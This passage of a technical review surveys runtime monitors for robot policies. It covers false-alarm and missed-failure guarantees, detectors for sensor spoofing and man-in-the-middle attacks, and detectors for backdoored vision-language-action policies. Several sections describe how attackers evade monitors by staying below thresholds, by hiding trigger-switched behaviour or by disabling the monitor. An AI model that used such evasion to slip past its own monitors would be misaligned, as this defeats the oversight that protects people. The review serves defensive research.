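A conformal threshold limits false alarms but gives no guarantee about missed failures. Podolinsky and colleagues used Learn then Test, a statistical procedure that checks candidate thresholds on labelled runs and keeps those that, with 90 per cent confidence, meet both a false-alarm target and an early-detection target. If no threshold qualifies, the procedure returns none.

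In 14 experiments on LIBERO-X, every threshold that Learn then Test returned met its targets for both false alarms and missed failures on familiar tasks. Simpler thresholds of the kind Sentinel uses met their false-alarm target in only 57 to 71 per cent of experiments. This comparison overstates the advantage of Learn then Test, which returned no threshold in 4 to 7 of the experiments at false-alarm targets of 15 per cent and above. It therefore supplied a working threshold in 7 to 10 experiments, compared with 8 to 10 for the simpler method. Its advantages were that the designer could tell when there was no working threshold and that it also covered missed failures.

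The simpler method's record on familiar tasks is also consistent with its theory. A conformal guarantee limits the false-alarm rate averaged over many possible sets of calibration runs, so an individual threshold can exceed the target fairly often. Unseen tasks are a more serious problem, because the guarantee assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. On these tasks, the simpler thresholds met their false-alarm target in at most 21 per cent of experiments. When Learn then Test returned a threshold, it met the target in 40 to 86 per cent of experiments.

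Having both rates also allows a designer to put a lower limit on precision. If a fraction p of runs fail, the monitor catches at least a share β of failures, and at most a share α of successful runs cause a false alarm, then

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) \ge \frac{p\beta}{p\beta + (1-p)\alpha}$$

With β = 0.6 and α = 0.2, the lower limit is 75 per cent if half of all runs fail, but about 14 per cent if one in twenty fails. Podolinsky and colleagues calculated limits of 58 to 71 per cent for their data.

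### A monitor that starts a recovery

In the tests so far, an alarm mostly ended the run or was recorded in the results. *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) connected its monitor to a program that could retry a failed step. The monitor is a vision-language model with four billion parameters that receives the instruction and the last eight sets of camera images. It estimates the current phase of the task (such as "pick" or "place"), the probability of failure, and the probability that the task is complete.

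Labelled failures are scarce, so the researchers first trained parts of the network on 25 hours of unlabelled robot recordings. The training task was to predict what the cameras would show after the robot carried out a known series of commands. They then trained the monitor on 52 or 100 labelled runs from four tasks and tested it on 66 others.

The extra training helped the monitor recognise phases but did not reliably help it detect failures. With 52 labelled runs, its average precision for failures, which summarises how many alarms are correct across all thresholds, was 46 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for Robometer. With 100 labelled runs, it was 72 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for Robometer. These averages come from only two training runs for each model, so the four-point gap could easily change.

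Single-moment training also made the output unstable. When the researchers gave an ordinary vision-language model eight images but trained it only on the label of the last one, its estimate of the phase changed without cause in 15 per cent of pairs of neighbouring moments. Training on all eight labels, with penalties for inconsistent answers, reduced this to 5 per cent. A recovery program that received the unstable estimates could repeat a step the robot had already finished.

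The complete system then ran 40 simulated trials of sorting tools and 40 real trials of packing reels.

| | Tool sorting (simulated) | Reel packing (real) |
|---|---|---|
| Failures detected | 11 of 12 | 15 of 18 |
| Successful recoveries | 11 of 11 | 13 of 15 |
| False recoveries started | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 39 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

Ajith and colleagues did not run the same trials without the monitor. But the number of incomplete tasks equals the number of failures from which the robot did not recover, one in simulation and five in reality. If every failure happened in a different trial and would have prevented completion without recovery, the robot would have completed 28 of 40 tasks in simulation and 22 of 40 in reality without the monitor and recovery program. Together, these would then account for 11 more completed tasks in simulation and 13 more in reality.

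The 40 trials produced no false recoveries, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 per cent. They are still better evidence than the RoboCop trial because they included normal operation and measured whether the robot finished its work. The researchers report that one verdict takes 180 to 200 milliseconds, but they do not report the delay between a failure and its detection.

### One detector or two

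The 2026 studies cast doubt on STAC, Sentinel's fast detector. Whenever researchers tested it on vision-language-action models, another monitor did much better. The first three rows of the table are from Park and colleagues, the fourth is from Bhardwaj and colleagues, and the last is from Podolinsky and colleagues.

| Policy and test | Measure | Guessing | STAC | Best monitor in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
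| OpenVLA, unseen LIBERO tasks | Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| π₀, unseen LIBERO tasks | Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| π₀.₅, unseen VLABench tasks | Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| π₀.₅, all six VLABench tasks | AUC | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | Early-detection score | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured an average AUC of 0.45 for STAC on a real arm, whereas Agia and colleagues had found 96 per cent accuracy in Close Box. Differences in conditions could explain much of the gap. Sentinel's designers trained a separate diffusion policy for each task and chose some of the tests to produce erratic behaviour. OpenVLA plans only one step at a time, so its successive plans do not overlap, and Park and colleagues had to compare neighbouring actions instead. They also drew only ten samples at each step, because sampling from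 a large policy is slow.

The mix of failures may matter even more. If most failures in the newer tests were stalls or confident mistakes, the plans would have stayed consistent and STAC would have missed those failures, as it missed more than half of the slow failures in Sentinel's own experiments. This explanation is unconfirmed because none of the three studies reports STAC's results separately for erratic and slow failures.

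The slow half of Sentinel also has a stronger competitor. Park and colleagues tested a vision-language model that repeatedly judged the video so far and raised an alarm after any negative verdict. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.71 and took 2.3 seconds per step, while their own detector reached 0.84 and took a thousandth of a second. However, the vision-language model had no training on robot failures, and stopping at the first negative verdict gave it many chances to raise a false alarm.

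These results are stronger evidence against the choice of detectors than against using two. The main experiments in the 2026 studies do not test Sentinel's full pair, so they cannot show whether the pair would still outperform either detector alone. But a poor fast detector can make a pair worse, because it adds false alarms while catching few extra failures.

The newer results also suggest that one recurrent network can detect failures across some of the range from sudden to slow. It can react to a sudden change in the activations and retain information about a run of small ones. Whether it does both equally well is unknown, because most studies pool all failures into a single score. A designer choosing between one detector and two needs the detection rate and delay for each kind of failure, at the same total false alarm rate.

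### From accidents to attacks

The methods for limiting false alarms also work fairly well for attack detection. A designer sets the threshold from healthy runs, which no attacker has affected, so the same limit on false alarms applies as long as the robot's tasks and surroundings stay similar. A guarantee about missed failures does not carry over, because the procedure that Podolinsky and colleagues used assumes that future failures resemble the labelled ones, and an attacker can choose a failure that does not.

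Temporal-difference training could also be useful, because it needs only the outcome of each run. A designer could add attacked runs labelled "failure", and the learner would link the harm to the earlier moments that led to it. The definition of success would have to include safety. If success only means that the cup reaches the shelf, a run counts as a success even if the arm first sweeps a knife off the table.

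An attack is harder to detect when it makes the robot do the wrong task well. Suppose somebody changes "put the knife in the bowl" to "put the knife on the chair" before the instruction reaches the policy. The arm moves smoothly and its successive plans agree, so STAC detects nothing. A Progress Probe may indicate that the robot is on schedule, because it reads the activations of a policy that is making good progress towards the chair. SAFE, VLA-TuG and the detector by Park and colleagues also read activations, but they were trained on runs in which the policy struggled, so they may miss the attack too. A backdoored policy, in which a hidden trigger switches the behaviour, could create the same problem without any change to the instruction.

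Outside observers such as Sentinel's vision-language model and RoboMonitor have a better chance, because they check the camera images against the task description. If they receive the original instruction through a channel the attacker cannot alter, they could detect that the knife is going to the wrong place. The closest evidence comes from the slow failures in Sentinel's experiments, where STAC and the vision-language model together caught 93 per cent of cases, most of which STAC alone had missed. But those policies failed by accident in unfamiliar conditions. An attacker could also feed false images to both the policy and the observer, or finish the harmful action within the 14 seconds GPT-4o needed to answer.

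Researchers could test much of this with equipment they already have by giving the policy one instruction and the monitor another. They could measure the false-alarm rate on runs where the instructions match. When the instructions differ, they could measure how often the monitor detects that a competent robot is doing the wrong job, and how long detection takes.

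## Tests against attackers who stay below the threshold

Most of the error rates so far come from running a fixed set of attacks and counting how many the monitor catches. An attacker who adapts can find out roughly where the alarm threshold lies and then use only attacks that stay below it. The average over a fixed set is therefore a very poor estimate of this attacker's chance of success.

A monitor's recall on a fixed set of attacks does not show how much damage an attacker can do by staying below its threshold. Suppose one monitor ignores position errors smaller than 5 centimetres. In a test with 99 attacks that shift the position by 20 centimetres and one that shifts it by 4, it catches 99 per cent. An attacker who knows the threshold always chooses 4 centimetres and is never caught, but this does no harm to a robot that keeps 30 centimetres from the wall. Suppose a second monitor ignores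 speed errors below 1 centimetre per second. It has higher recall, because it catches every attack in a test where each one changes the speed by 10 centimetres per second. But it allows far more damage, because an error of 0.9 centimetres per second, if nothing corrects it, moves the robot 54 centimetres in a minute.

A more useful measure is the greatest harm an attacker can do before the alarm:

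$$H = \max_{a}\; d_a(\tau_a)$$

Here a is an attack, dₐ(t) is how far it has pushed the robot off course by time t, and τₐ is the time of the alarm, or the end of the run if no alarm comes. Monitors must be compared at the same false-alarm rate, because one that raised alarms constantly would have an H near zero. Tests can't cover every attack, so the worst harm found in a test is only a lower limit on H unless a proof covers the remaining attacks.

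### A robot with three ways to find its position

Guo, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots*, tested a conventional detector called RIDS on a Khepera, a small robot with two driven wheels. The robot had a laser scanner, an indoor positioning system that used motion-capture cameras, and wheel encoders, which measure how far each wheel has turned. Each can provide an estimate of the robot's position, but a majority vote among the three would fail if an attacker corrupted two in the same way, so RIDS also uses the robot's commands.

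RIDS tests several hypotheses in parallel, each assuming that a different sensor (the trusted sensor) is reliable. Under each hypothesis, it predicts the robot's new position from the old one and the latest command. It treats a gap between this prediction and the trusted sensor's reading as a sign that the wheels did not move as commanded, and corrects the prediction. It then compares the corrected prediction with the other sensors' readings. Trusting a corrupted sensor leaves a larger mismatch, so RIDS accepts the hypothesis that fits best.

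RIDS then uses a chi-square test to check whether the estimated tampering is too large to be noise. For the sensors, Guo and colleagues set a threshold that noise alone should exceed on 0.5 per cent of readings, and RIDS raises the alarm after two such readings in a row. If the noise were independent and matched the model, it would trigger a false alarm about once in 40,000 readings. The wheel test uses a 5 per cent significance level and requires three positives out of six.

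In 20 runs, 11 of them with attacks, the average false-positive rate was 0.86 per cent of moments and the average false-negative rate was 0.97 per cent. Many of the errors came just after an attack started or stopped, before the alarm rule had responded to the change. In one run where only the wheels were attacked, RIDS also reported a sensor attack 1 per cent of the time, far more than expected from the noise model. The average detection delay was 0.35 seconds for sensor attacks and 0.61 seconds for wheel attacks. The abstract's figure of 0.40 seconds matches the average of all 16 delays in the results.

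These attacks were well above the threshold. Those on the positioning system shifted the reported position by 7 or 10 centimetres, and the altered wheel commands changed the speed by about 4 centimetres per second. Guo and colleagues also looked for the largest changes that RIDS would not detect. A position shift had to stay under 2 centimetres, and a speed change under about 0.6 centimetres per second. The 2-centimetre limit is much more useful than the two error rates for deciding how much room to leave around the robot.

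If uncorrected, the speed change could add up to 27 centimetres over the robot's route, which took at least 45 seconds. Guo and colleagues argue that the controller would prevent this by steering the robot back to its planned path. Their argument is convincing as long as the position data are accurate to within the same 2 centimetres. They also considered an attacker who switches targets so quickly that the alarm rule treats each change as a brief fault. They dismissed this threat because detection was fast, but did not report testing it.

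### A drone that needs 15 seconds

Detection took much longer in the drone and rover tests of DeLorean reported in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2024). DeLorean, which the group first described in 2022, takes over after a detector raises the alarm. It identifies which sensors the attacker has corrupted and replaces their readings with estimates calculated from a stored history of the vehicle's motion. The detector came from the group's earlier work and uses CUSUM to add up errors.

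The stored history has to come from before the attack, so Dash and colleagues measured how long a stealthy attack could last before the alarm, using false readings with a constant error. Detection took less than 3.3 seconds when the attack affected all the sensors at once, and about 15 to 18 seconds when it affected only GPS. They set the length of each history window accordingly, from 15 seconds on one drone to 18.5 on a ground rover. These windows, mentioned alongside the randomness monitor, store data for recovery and are not evidence windows.

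Even if the window is as long as the longest detection delay, DeLorean can still use false data. It records one window after another, and when the alarm comes, it discards the current window and uses the previous one. Suppose the windows last 15 seconds, an attack starts 10 seconds into one of them, and the alarm comes 15 seconds later. By then DeLorean is 10 seconds into the next window, so it goes back to a record whose last 5 seconds contain false data. Keeping two earlier windows would fix this.

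Dash and colleagues simulated a drone with a 15.5-second window and tried three attacks designed with knowledge of that window. An attack whose error grew gradually started 10 seconds into the flight, and the detector caught it at 25 seconds. The delay was shorter than the window, but the attack had still entered the stored history, and it pushed the drone 3.28 metres off course. An intermittent attack also corrupted the history and caused a 2.1-metre deviation. The detector caught the third attack, which added random errors to all the sensors, within a single window.

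The drone recovered each time because the false data in the history were small. Dash and colleagues conclude that DeLorean ensures detection within one window, but this does not fit two of their three tests. They also count a mission as successful if it ends less than 10 metres from the destination, which is generous. A deviation of 3.28 metres may be harmless over a field, but it could make a drone hit a building. Each test was a single simulated flight, so a more determined search might well find a more damaging attack.

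Spare sensors probably explain much of the difference between 0.35 seconds on the Khepera and 15 seconds on the drones. The Khepera's laser scanner measures distances to walls at known positions, so the detector can catch a false position almost immediately, however slowly the attacker introduced it. The drones had only GPS to measure horizontal position directly, so their detector had to compare it with a position predicted from the vehicle's motion. Small errors in that prediction can hide a small attack until enough evidence accumulates. A designer may therefore gain more from a second position sensor than from a longer evidence window, which would also slow the response to sudden attacks.

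A long recovery history has no such effect on detection, and DeLorean's took up only about half a megabyte. But it can make recovery less accurate, because after an alarm the vehicle has to calculate its present position from an older starting point, and errors in its motion model have longer to build up. The same trade-off applies to RoboCop, which resets the controller to an earlier state.

DeLorean's diagnosis of the affected sensors also serves as a check on the alarm. In 20 simulated flights in wind without an attack, it led to an unnecessary recovery on one flight, while three simpler methods each did so on three or four. That difference is encouraging but could easily be due to chance. The diagnosis looks for large jumps between consecutive states, with a threshold of 3.4 to 5.2 metres for position on one of the drones. A slowly growing GPS error may never produce such a jump. Dash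 and colleagues report the diagnosis's accuracy for GPS errors of 5 to 50 metres, so it is unclear how well it works on slow attacks.

### Checking the data against learned values

If a robot's controller was trained by reinforcement learning, its Q-values can also be used to check incoming data. *Secure Reinforcement Learning And The Detection of Man-In-The-Middle-Attacks* (Rani, 2023) proposes such a check, called Bellman deviation detection. The attacker sits between the controller and the robot, and at first only listens to learn how the robot responds to commands. Later, the attacker sends the controller invented states that look like normal operation while steering the real robot somewhere else.

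The controller has no explicit model of the robot with which to expose the deception, but it does have its Q-values. The Bellman equation, on which Q-learning relies, requires the value of an action to equal the average of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. For every step, the test calculates the deviation from this rule:

$$d = \hat Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \hat V(s')$$

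Here V̂(s′) is the estimated value of the best action in the next state, and hats mark learned estimates. The deviation is the bracketed term from the Q-learning update with its sign reversed. Individual deviations vary because the next state is partly random, so the test averages them separately for each state-action pair.

With perfect Q-values, the averages would approach zero in normal operation. If each Q-value can be wrong by up to ε, the first term adds an error of at most ε and the last term at most γε. In the long run, then, no average should exceed (1+γ)ε in absolute value.

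During an attack, the next states come from the attacker's model of the robot. Mistakes in that model shift the averages, and Φ is the smallest such shift over all combinations of state and action. The controller's own errors can hide as much as (1+γ)ε of the shift, so under attack the averages should be at least Φ − (1+γ)ε in size. Rani's test uses an estimate of this lower limit as its alarm threshold. To guarantee an alarm under attack and none in normal operation, the threshold must be above the largest average that normal operation can produce:

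$$\Phi - (1+\gamma)\varepsilon > (1+\gamma)\varepsilon, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \Phi > 2(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$$

Rani calls this the informational advantage condition. In effect, the defender has to know the system better than the attacker does.

In an invented example, an action leads to a state worth 10 points in 80 per cent of cases and to one worth 5 points in the rest, for an average of 9. The attacker has slightly misjudged the robot and produces the better state only 70 per cent of the time, for an average of 8.5. With γ = 0.9, the deviation shifts by 0.45. If this is the smallest shift and ε is 0.1, the condition requires a shift of more than 0.38, so the test will eventually detect the attack. If ε is 0.2, the condition requires more than 0.76, so detection is no longer guaranteed.

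The test can detect only mistakes that change the expected value. If two shelves in a warehouse have the same value to the controller, the attacker can report one in place of the other without shifting any average. If the attacker has learned even one combination of state and action perfectly, Φ is zero and the formal guarantee no longer applies, although the test may still detect mistakes in the others.

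#### The 2026 extension

Rani and Franceschetti made the test more practical in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The threshold in the 2023 version depended on an estimate of the attacker's error, which a defender is unlikely to have. The new threshold, (1+γ)ε, depends only on the defender's own error, but checking whether the guarantee applies still requires Φ.

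The analysis also covers attackers who are active only part of the time. If the attacker is active for a fraction ν of the time, the shift in the long-run average is multiplied by ν, so the condition becomes νΦ > 2(1+γ)ε. In the example with ε = 0.1, an attacker who is active half the time reduces the shift from 0.45 to 0.225, which is below the required 0.38.

A late attack also takes longer to detect for the same reason. The proofs show that the start time makes no difference in the end, but the average includes every reading since monitoring began. Suppose the average is zero after an hour of normal driving, and an attack then shifts each new deviation by 0.45. The average passes the threshold of 0.19 only once the attack accounts for 42 per cent of the readings, which takes about 44 minutes. CUSUM avoids most of this delay because normal readings cannot push its total below zero. A Bellman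 test that used only recent readings would also react faster, but the proofs would no longer cover it.

Rani and Franceschetti's main new theorem is that the defender's training time must grow in proportion to the attacker's for the defender to keep its advantage. They also prove that no detector can get by with slower growth. But their expression for the required time contains the factor (1+γ)²/(1−γ)³, which is about 9 for a discount factor γ of 0.4, 3,600 for 0.9 and 4 million for 0.99. A controller with a long look-ahead horizon may therefore need far more experience before it can use this test.

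The experiment used a discount factor of 0.4, which corresponds to a horizon of less than two steps. It simulated a random walk over 11 positions, with the highest reward in the middle. The defender trained for five episodes of 1,000 steps and the attacker for one, and the test separated attack from normal operation as predicted. A larger set of simulations ran 1,000 trials for each combination of training times. A roughly straight line divided the combinations in which the defender usually detected the attack from those in which it usually did not, which supports the claim of proportional growth. A robot with continuous sensor readings would need a neural network to estimate its Q-values, an extension that Rani and Franceschetti leave for future work.

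### Training the detector and the attacker together

Kurt and colleagues trained their power-grid detector on weak attacks, hoping that only harmless ones would then escape detection. A designer can go further and train an attacker to find the detector's weaknesses. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka, 2026) does this for road traffic. Its detector makes the same kind of decision as a runtime monitor, although the system does not control robots.

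In their simulation, the attacker adds false delays to the travel times that a navigation service shows for each road. Drivers change their routes and create real traffic jams. At every step, the detector receives the reported travel times with a five-step history and decides whether to raise an alarm. A correct alarm ends the attack. A false one costs a fixed penalty, so the detector's total cost is

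$$\text{total travel time} + C_f \times \text{number of false alarms}$$

The attacker tries to maximise travel time, which is a direct measure of harm. An undetected attack does little harm if it hardly delays anyone.

Training starts with an attacker that does nothing and a detector that never raises an alarm. Reinforcement learning then finds the best attack it can against the current detector, and then the best detector it can against the current attacks. Both sides keep their earlier strategies. After each round, the program calculates a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. In the equilibrium, each side may choose at random among several strategies.

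A small invented game illustrates why mixing can help. The table gives the metres a robot is off course when the alarm comes.

| | Sudden attack | Slow attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fast detector | 1 | 6 |
| Slow detector | 5 | 2 |

If the designer always uses the fast detector, the attacker chooses the slow attack and does 6 metres of damage; if the designer always uses the slow detector, the attacker chooses the fast attack and does 5 metres. If the designer picks at random, using the fast detector on three runs out of eight and the slow one on the rest, both attacks cause 3.5 metres of damage on average, so knowing the odds does not help the attacker. Running both detectors at once might do better, but it would add false alarms.

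Eghtesad and colleagues tested their method on two artificial road networks and on the network of Sioux Falls, South Dakota. With the equilibrium detector running, the worst attack appears from their results section to have increased travel time by 35, 24 and 38 per cent. The detector performed 4, 34 and 14 per cent better than the best alternative defence. These figures do not match the paper's conclusion, which gives a limit of 34 per cent and an advantage of 22 per cent. The trained attacker was 11 to 22 per cent more effective than the best simple attack, so testing with only the simple attacks would have made the defences look better than they were.

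"Worst" here means the worst attack that reinforcement learning found. The method provably reaches an equilibrium if each side always finds its best response, but a neural network may miss that response, so a stronger learner could find a more damaging attack.

Eghtesad and colleagues gave the false-alarm penalty a much weaker test. They expect it to teach the detector to ignore harmless congestion, such as a queue behind an accident. But they varied the number of vehicles on each route by only 0.05 per cent, so there was very little ordinary variation in the traffic. They report total travel time but no separate false-alarm rate. The penalty also applies only when nobody is attacking, and in the game the attacker chooses strategically how often that happens. On a real road, most days are attack-free because few people try to attack. An operator would have to measure false alarms on ordinary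 traffic before using the detector.

None of the robot trials described so far tested a monitor trained by reinforcement learning against an attacker who adapted to it. Of the trials on physical robots, RoboCop came closest. The 20 attacks used in that trial had got past the software check, but Kaur and colleagues do not describe tuning them to evade the online monitor. The routing study included an adaptive attacker but no robot. Researchers could apply its method to the small car by training an attacker in the simulator to push the car as far as possible from its line before the alarm goes off, with the false-alarm rate held fixed. They could then repeat the worst attacks on the real car at low speed.

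### Backdoored robot policies

An attacker may also put a backdoor in a robot's policy before anyone installs it, so that a hidden trigger, such as a particular object on the table, switches the robot's behaviour. *TMT* (2026) describes a detector for backdoors in vision-language-action models. The detector's training uses only runs without the trigger and no reinforcement learning.

The detector has two parts, and either can raise the alarm. The first learns what the policy's inputs normally look like after the network converts them into lists of numbers, given the previous set of inputs. The second learns how these numbers normally change from one layer of the network to the next. A trigger can disrupt these changes even when the robot's individual movements look ordinary.

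The researchers fitted the detector to three of the ten LIBERO-10 household tasks and tested it on the others. They used three previously published backdoors. BadVLA makes the robot fail its task, GoBA redirects it towards the attacker's goal, and DropVLA makes it open its gripper. Delay is the average number of times the policy planned new movements between the trigger and the alarm, counting only the attacks the detector caught.

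| Backdoor | Attacks missed | False alarms on normal runs | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 0% | 0.57% | 0 |
| GoBA | 16.57% | 8.57% | 0.28 |
| DropVLA | 26.4% | 0% | 5.68 |

The detector caught BadVLA immediately, but so did two of the ten competing methods, and disrupted behaviour is probably the easiest kind to notice. GoBA is harder to detect because the robot competently carries out the wrong task. The best competing method caught 43 per cent of GoBA attacks and raised false alarms on 43 per cent of normal runs. With DropVLA, late alarms make the problem worse than the share of missed attacks suggests. If the gripper is holding a knife, an alarm five or six plans later may come after the knife has fallen.

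For GoBA, the detector would interrupt about one normal run in 12. If the trigger appeared in one run out of 1,000, only about 1 per cent of the alarms would be correct. Much of the difficulty comes from unfamiliar tasks. When the researchers fitted the detector to normal runs of all the tasks, the false-alarm rate for GoBA fell to 0.6 per cent and the share of attacks it missed fell to 4.6 per cent. The threshold of a competing method, STRIP, transferred badly to the unfamiliar tasks. On those tasks, STRIP scored a GoBA run higher than a normal run 94 per cent of the time, but its threshold caught only 4 per cent of the attacks.

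The second part of the detector also depends on an earlier incident. It monitors one transition between layers, which it can choose only after the first part has flagged a triggered run on a familiar task and further checks have confirmed it. In the DropVLA test on unfamiliar tasks, the first part alone caught 15.2 per cent of the attacks and the second caught 73.6 per cent. If an attacker's trigger first appears during an unfamiliar task, the detector would therefore probably be much weaker than the table suggests.

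On a real WidowX arm with the GoBA backdoor, the detector caught every attack and raised no false alarms on two unfamiliar tasks. The reported percentages imply 60 normal runs, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 5 per cent. RND, a simpler method that learns the normal pattern of the robot's own state, scored the same. The real test was probably much easier than the simulated one, where RND caught fewer than 1 per cent of the GoBA attacks and raised false alarms on 37 per cent of normal runs.

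The main experiments in *TMT* used fixed backdoors. An attacker who trains a backdoored policy also shapes the internal numbers that the detector reads, and could try to keep them close to normal when the trigger appears. The results do not show how much harm such an attacker could do.

### Protecting the monitor and its evidence

A sensitive detector is of little use if the attacker can switch it off. Guo and colleagues assume that at least one sensor is clean and that nobody can tamper with the planner, the part of the robot's software that contains RIDS. They suggest running the planner on a separate chip, in a protected part of the processor or on a remote computer. RoboCop's monitor shares the car's computer with programs that may be malicious. If one of them gained control of the whole computer, it could stop the monitor or replace its readings, and the monitor's measured error rates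 would no longer apply.

Isolated execution, used in a system called Janus, protects the monitor's program from the rest of the robot's software but leaves sensor readings unprotected until they arrive. If an attacker changes every sensor value consistently on the way to the monitor, the program will work as intended and still produce the wrong result.

A detector called ViSTR-GP compares a robot arm's joint-sensor readings with images from a camera independent of the robot, which can show that the arm is not where the sensors indicate. The comparison must run on a secure computer, and the images must reach it by a separate route. The Khepera's positioning system also used external cameras, but in some of the attacks by Guo and colleagues, malicious code altered the system's data after the cameras had measured the position correctly.

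An outside camera can't detect a shift smaller than its own measurement error. It also has to keep the robot in view, which is much easier for an arm bolted to a factory floor than for a car driving through corridors. Isolation and the camera work well together, because isolation protects the monitor's verdict while the camera supplies evidence that the robot's software can't change.

Neither is enough against a backdoored policy. The joint sensors may give accurate readings while the arm carries out the attacker's task, so a camera used only to check those sensors will find no discrepancy. Like RoboMonitor and other outside observers, the monitor also needs a trustworthy copy of the operator's instruction.

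## How far the reported error rates can be trusted

Some of the error rates above come from a single trained monitor, a simple simulator or a few runs. A 2026 review counted similar weaknesses in security research that uses reinforcement learning.

### Faults in published studies

*The Pitfalls of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 papers, published between 2018 and 2025, that apply reinforcement learning with neural networks to security problems. The reviewers started with 1,603 search results, kept the 363 that appeared at a leading venue or had more than ten citations a year, and then filtered those by topic, language and length. Two reviewers independently checked each paper for 11 faults. They agreed on 81.5 per cent of the verdicts and settled unclear cases in the paper's favour.

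| Fault | Papers clearly affected | Papers partly affected |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence that training had settled | 28 | 19 |
| Missing settings for the learner | 21 | 24 |
| No analysis of variation between training runs | 38 | 6 |
| Hidden information ignored | 20 | 20 |
| Incomplete definition of the problem | 4 | 35 |
| Changing conditions or opponents ignored | 23 | 13 |
| Unclear source of the improvement | 15 | 18 |
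| No good reason for using reinforcement learning | 8 | 21 |
| Oversimplified simulator | 12 | 15 |
| Wrong model of the problem | 17 | 6 |
| Assumptions that fail in practice | 10 | 9 |

Each of the 66 papers in the review had at least two faults. The average was 5.8 per paper, or about three counting only the clear cases and not the partial ones. The review provides little evidence about how common these faults are in work on robot monitors, because only four of the papers concern cyber-physical systems, the category that includes robots and power grids. The reviewers also excluded learners that store their values in a table, such as the power-grid detector.

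McFadden and colleagues also tested how much the faults matter. In a simulated computer network, where the best possible score is zero, they trained a defender against an attacker that goes straight for the most important server. The defender averaged −19.0 against that attacker, but −104.1 against one that takes over the rest of the network on the way. Training against both attackers improved the second score to −79.2 but worsened the first to −40.2. The overall average barely changed, from −61.4 to −60.2, so mixed training mainly spread the losses more evenly between the two attackers.

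A defender trained to move before the attacker in each round also scored lower when the order was reversed, falling from −17.2 to −72.7. A robot monitor could have a similar problem if, in simulation, its verdict always arrives before the next command reaches the motors, but on the real robot it sometimes arrives late.

Simple test environments also inflated the results. One program looks for ways to insert malicious database commands into websites. It found 88.5 per cent of the weaknesses in sites that did not filter their input but 41.1 per cent in sites that did, although it had trained on both kinds.

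Giving another attack program a more detailed state raised the share of weaknesses it found from 75.2 to 85.3 per cent, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Even with 20 training runs for each version, the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlapped (59.4 to 90.9 and 76.7 to 94.0). McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five training runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims.

Miller and colleagues ran a hundred tests on their best saved network. Those tests can measure that network's reliability, but they don't show whether a second round of training would produce an equally good one. Checking this requires training the robot monitor repeatedly.

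The power-grid and drone studies also had simplified simulators and weak baselines, and the robot trials lacked adaptive attackers. To make baselines fairer, McFadden and colleagues recommend giving all methods the same information and including a baseline that acts at random. For a robot monitor, the random baseline should stop the robot as often as the learned monitor does.

### One benchmark for sudden and gradual change

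*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on the same disturbances in a simulated moon lander with eight sensor values and four engine commands. The lander's controller was trained with reinforcement learning, but none of the detectors were. Each detector learned from 30 clean runs and then scored 20 runs with each of nine disturbances, which began at step 166 of a run of up to 500 steps.

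Five disturbances altered the recorded readings by adding noise, removing values, shuffling values in time, shifting them suddenly to a new range, or delaying them by up to ten steps. The other four acted on the lander in flight, so its controller could react. One jammed the engine command. Another suddenly multiplied every movement by a constant, and a third did this only when the controller fired the main engine. The last increased the multiplier gradually over 200 steps.

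Some detectors' scores rise during a run even when nothing is wrong. One detector, which measures how fast similar trajectories move apart, seemed to distinguish the steps before a disturbance from those after it, with an average AUC of 0.90. But when the researchers pretended that a disturbance had begun at step 166 of a clean run, its AUC was still 0.81. They therefore compared each disturbed step with the same step of a clean run, which reduced the AUC to 0.54, close to guessing.

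On robot arms, the difference in length between failed and successful runs can be similarly misleading. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, calculated that flagging runs by elapsed time alone would catch every failure in one set of simulated tasks, with false alarms on only 10 per cent of successful runs. Once they corrected for run length, elapsed time had an AUC of 0.50, which is no better than chance.

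The table shows the detector with the best AUC for each disturbance. The time-series detector summarises a window of recent readings, the density detector measures how rare a reading is in clean data, and the transition model predicts the next state from the current state and command. The fourth column gives the share of clean steps flagged at a threshold that catches 95 per cent of disturbed steps. The delays are based on the detectors' own thresholds, and a run without an alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps.

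| Disturbance | Best detector | AUC | Clean steps flagged | Mean delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy, missing or shuffled readings | Time series | 0.998–0.999 | 0% | 0–0.9 |
| Sudden shift in readings | Density | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 |
| Sudden change in motion | Transition model | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Jammed engine command | Density | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Gradual change in motion | Transition model | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
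| Delayed readings | Transition model | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Change only with the main engine | Transition model | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

The sudden and gradual changes in motion are the closest comparison, because both use the same multiplier. The gradual change had a lower AUC, but it averaged only about 70 per cent of full strength over the rest of the run. Judging from the paper's results for weaker sudden changes, a sudden change of that average strength would have an AUC of about 0.87, almost the same as the gradual one. However, with the threshold set to catch 95 per cent of disturbed steps, the detector would flag only about 31 per cent of clean steps for the sudden change, compared with 49 per cent for the gradual one. The rate is higher for the gradual change because its first steps look almost normal, and the threshold must be low enough to catch many of them.

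The transition model also raised its alarms very late. Its threshold was the highest score from a separate set of clean data, and most disturbed steps scored below it. The time-series detector had a slightly lower AUC for both changes in motion (0.90 and 0.80), but it raised the alarm after 27 steps for the sudden change and 81 for the gradual one.

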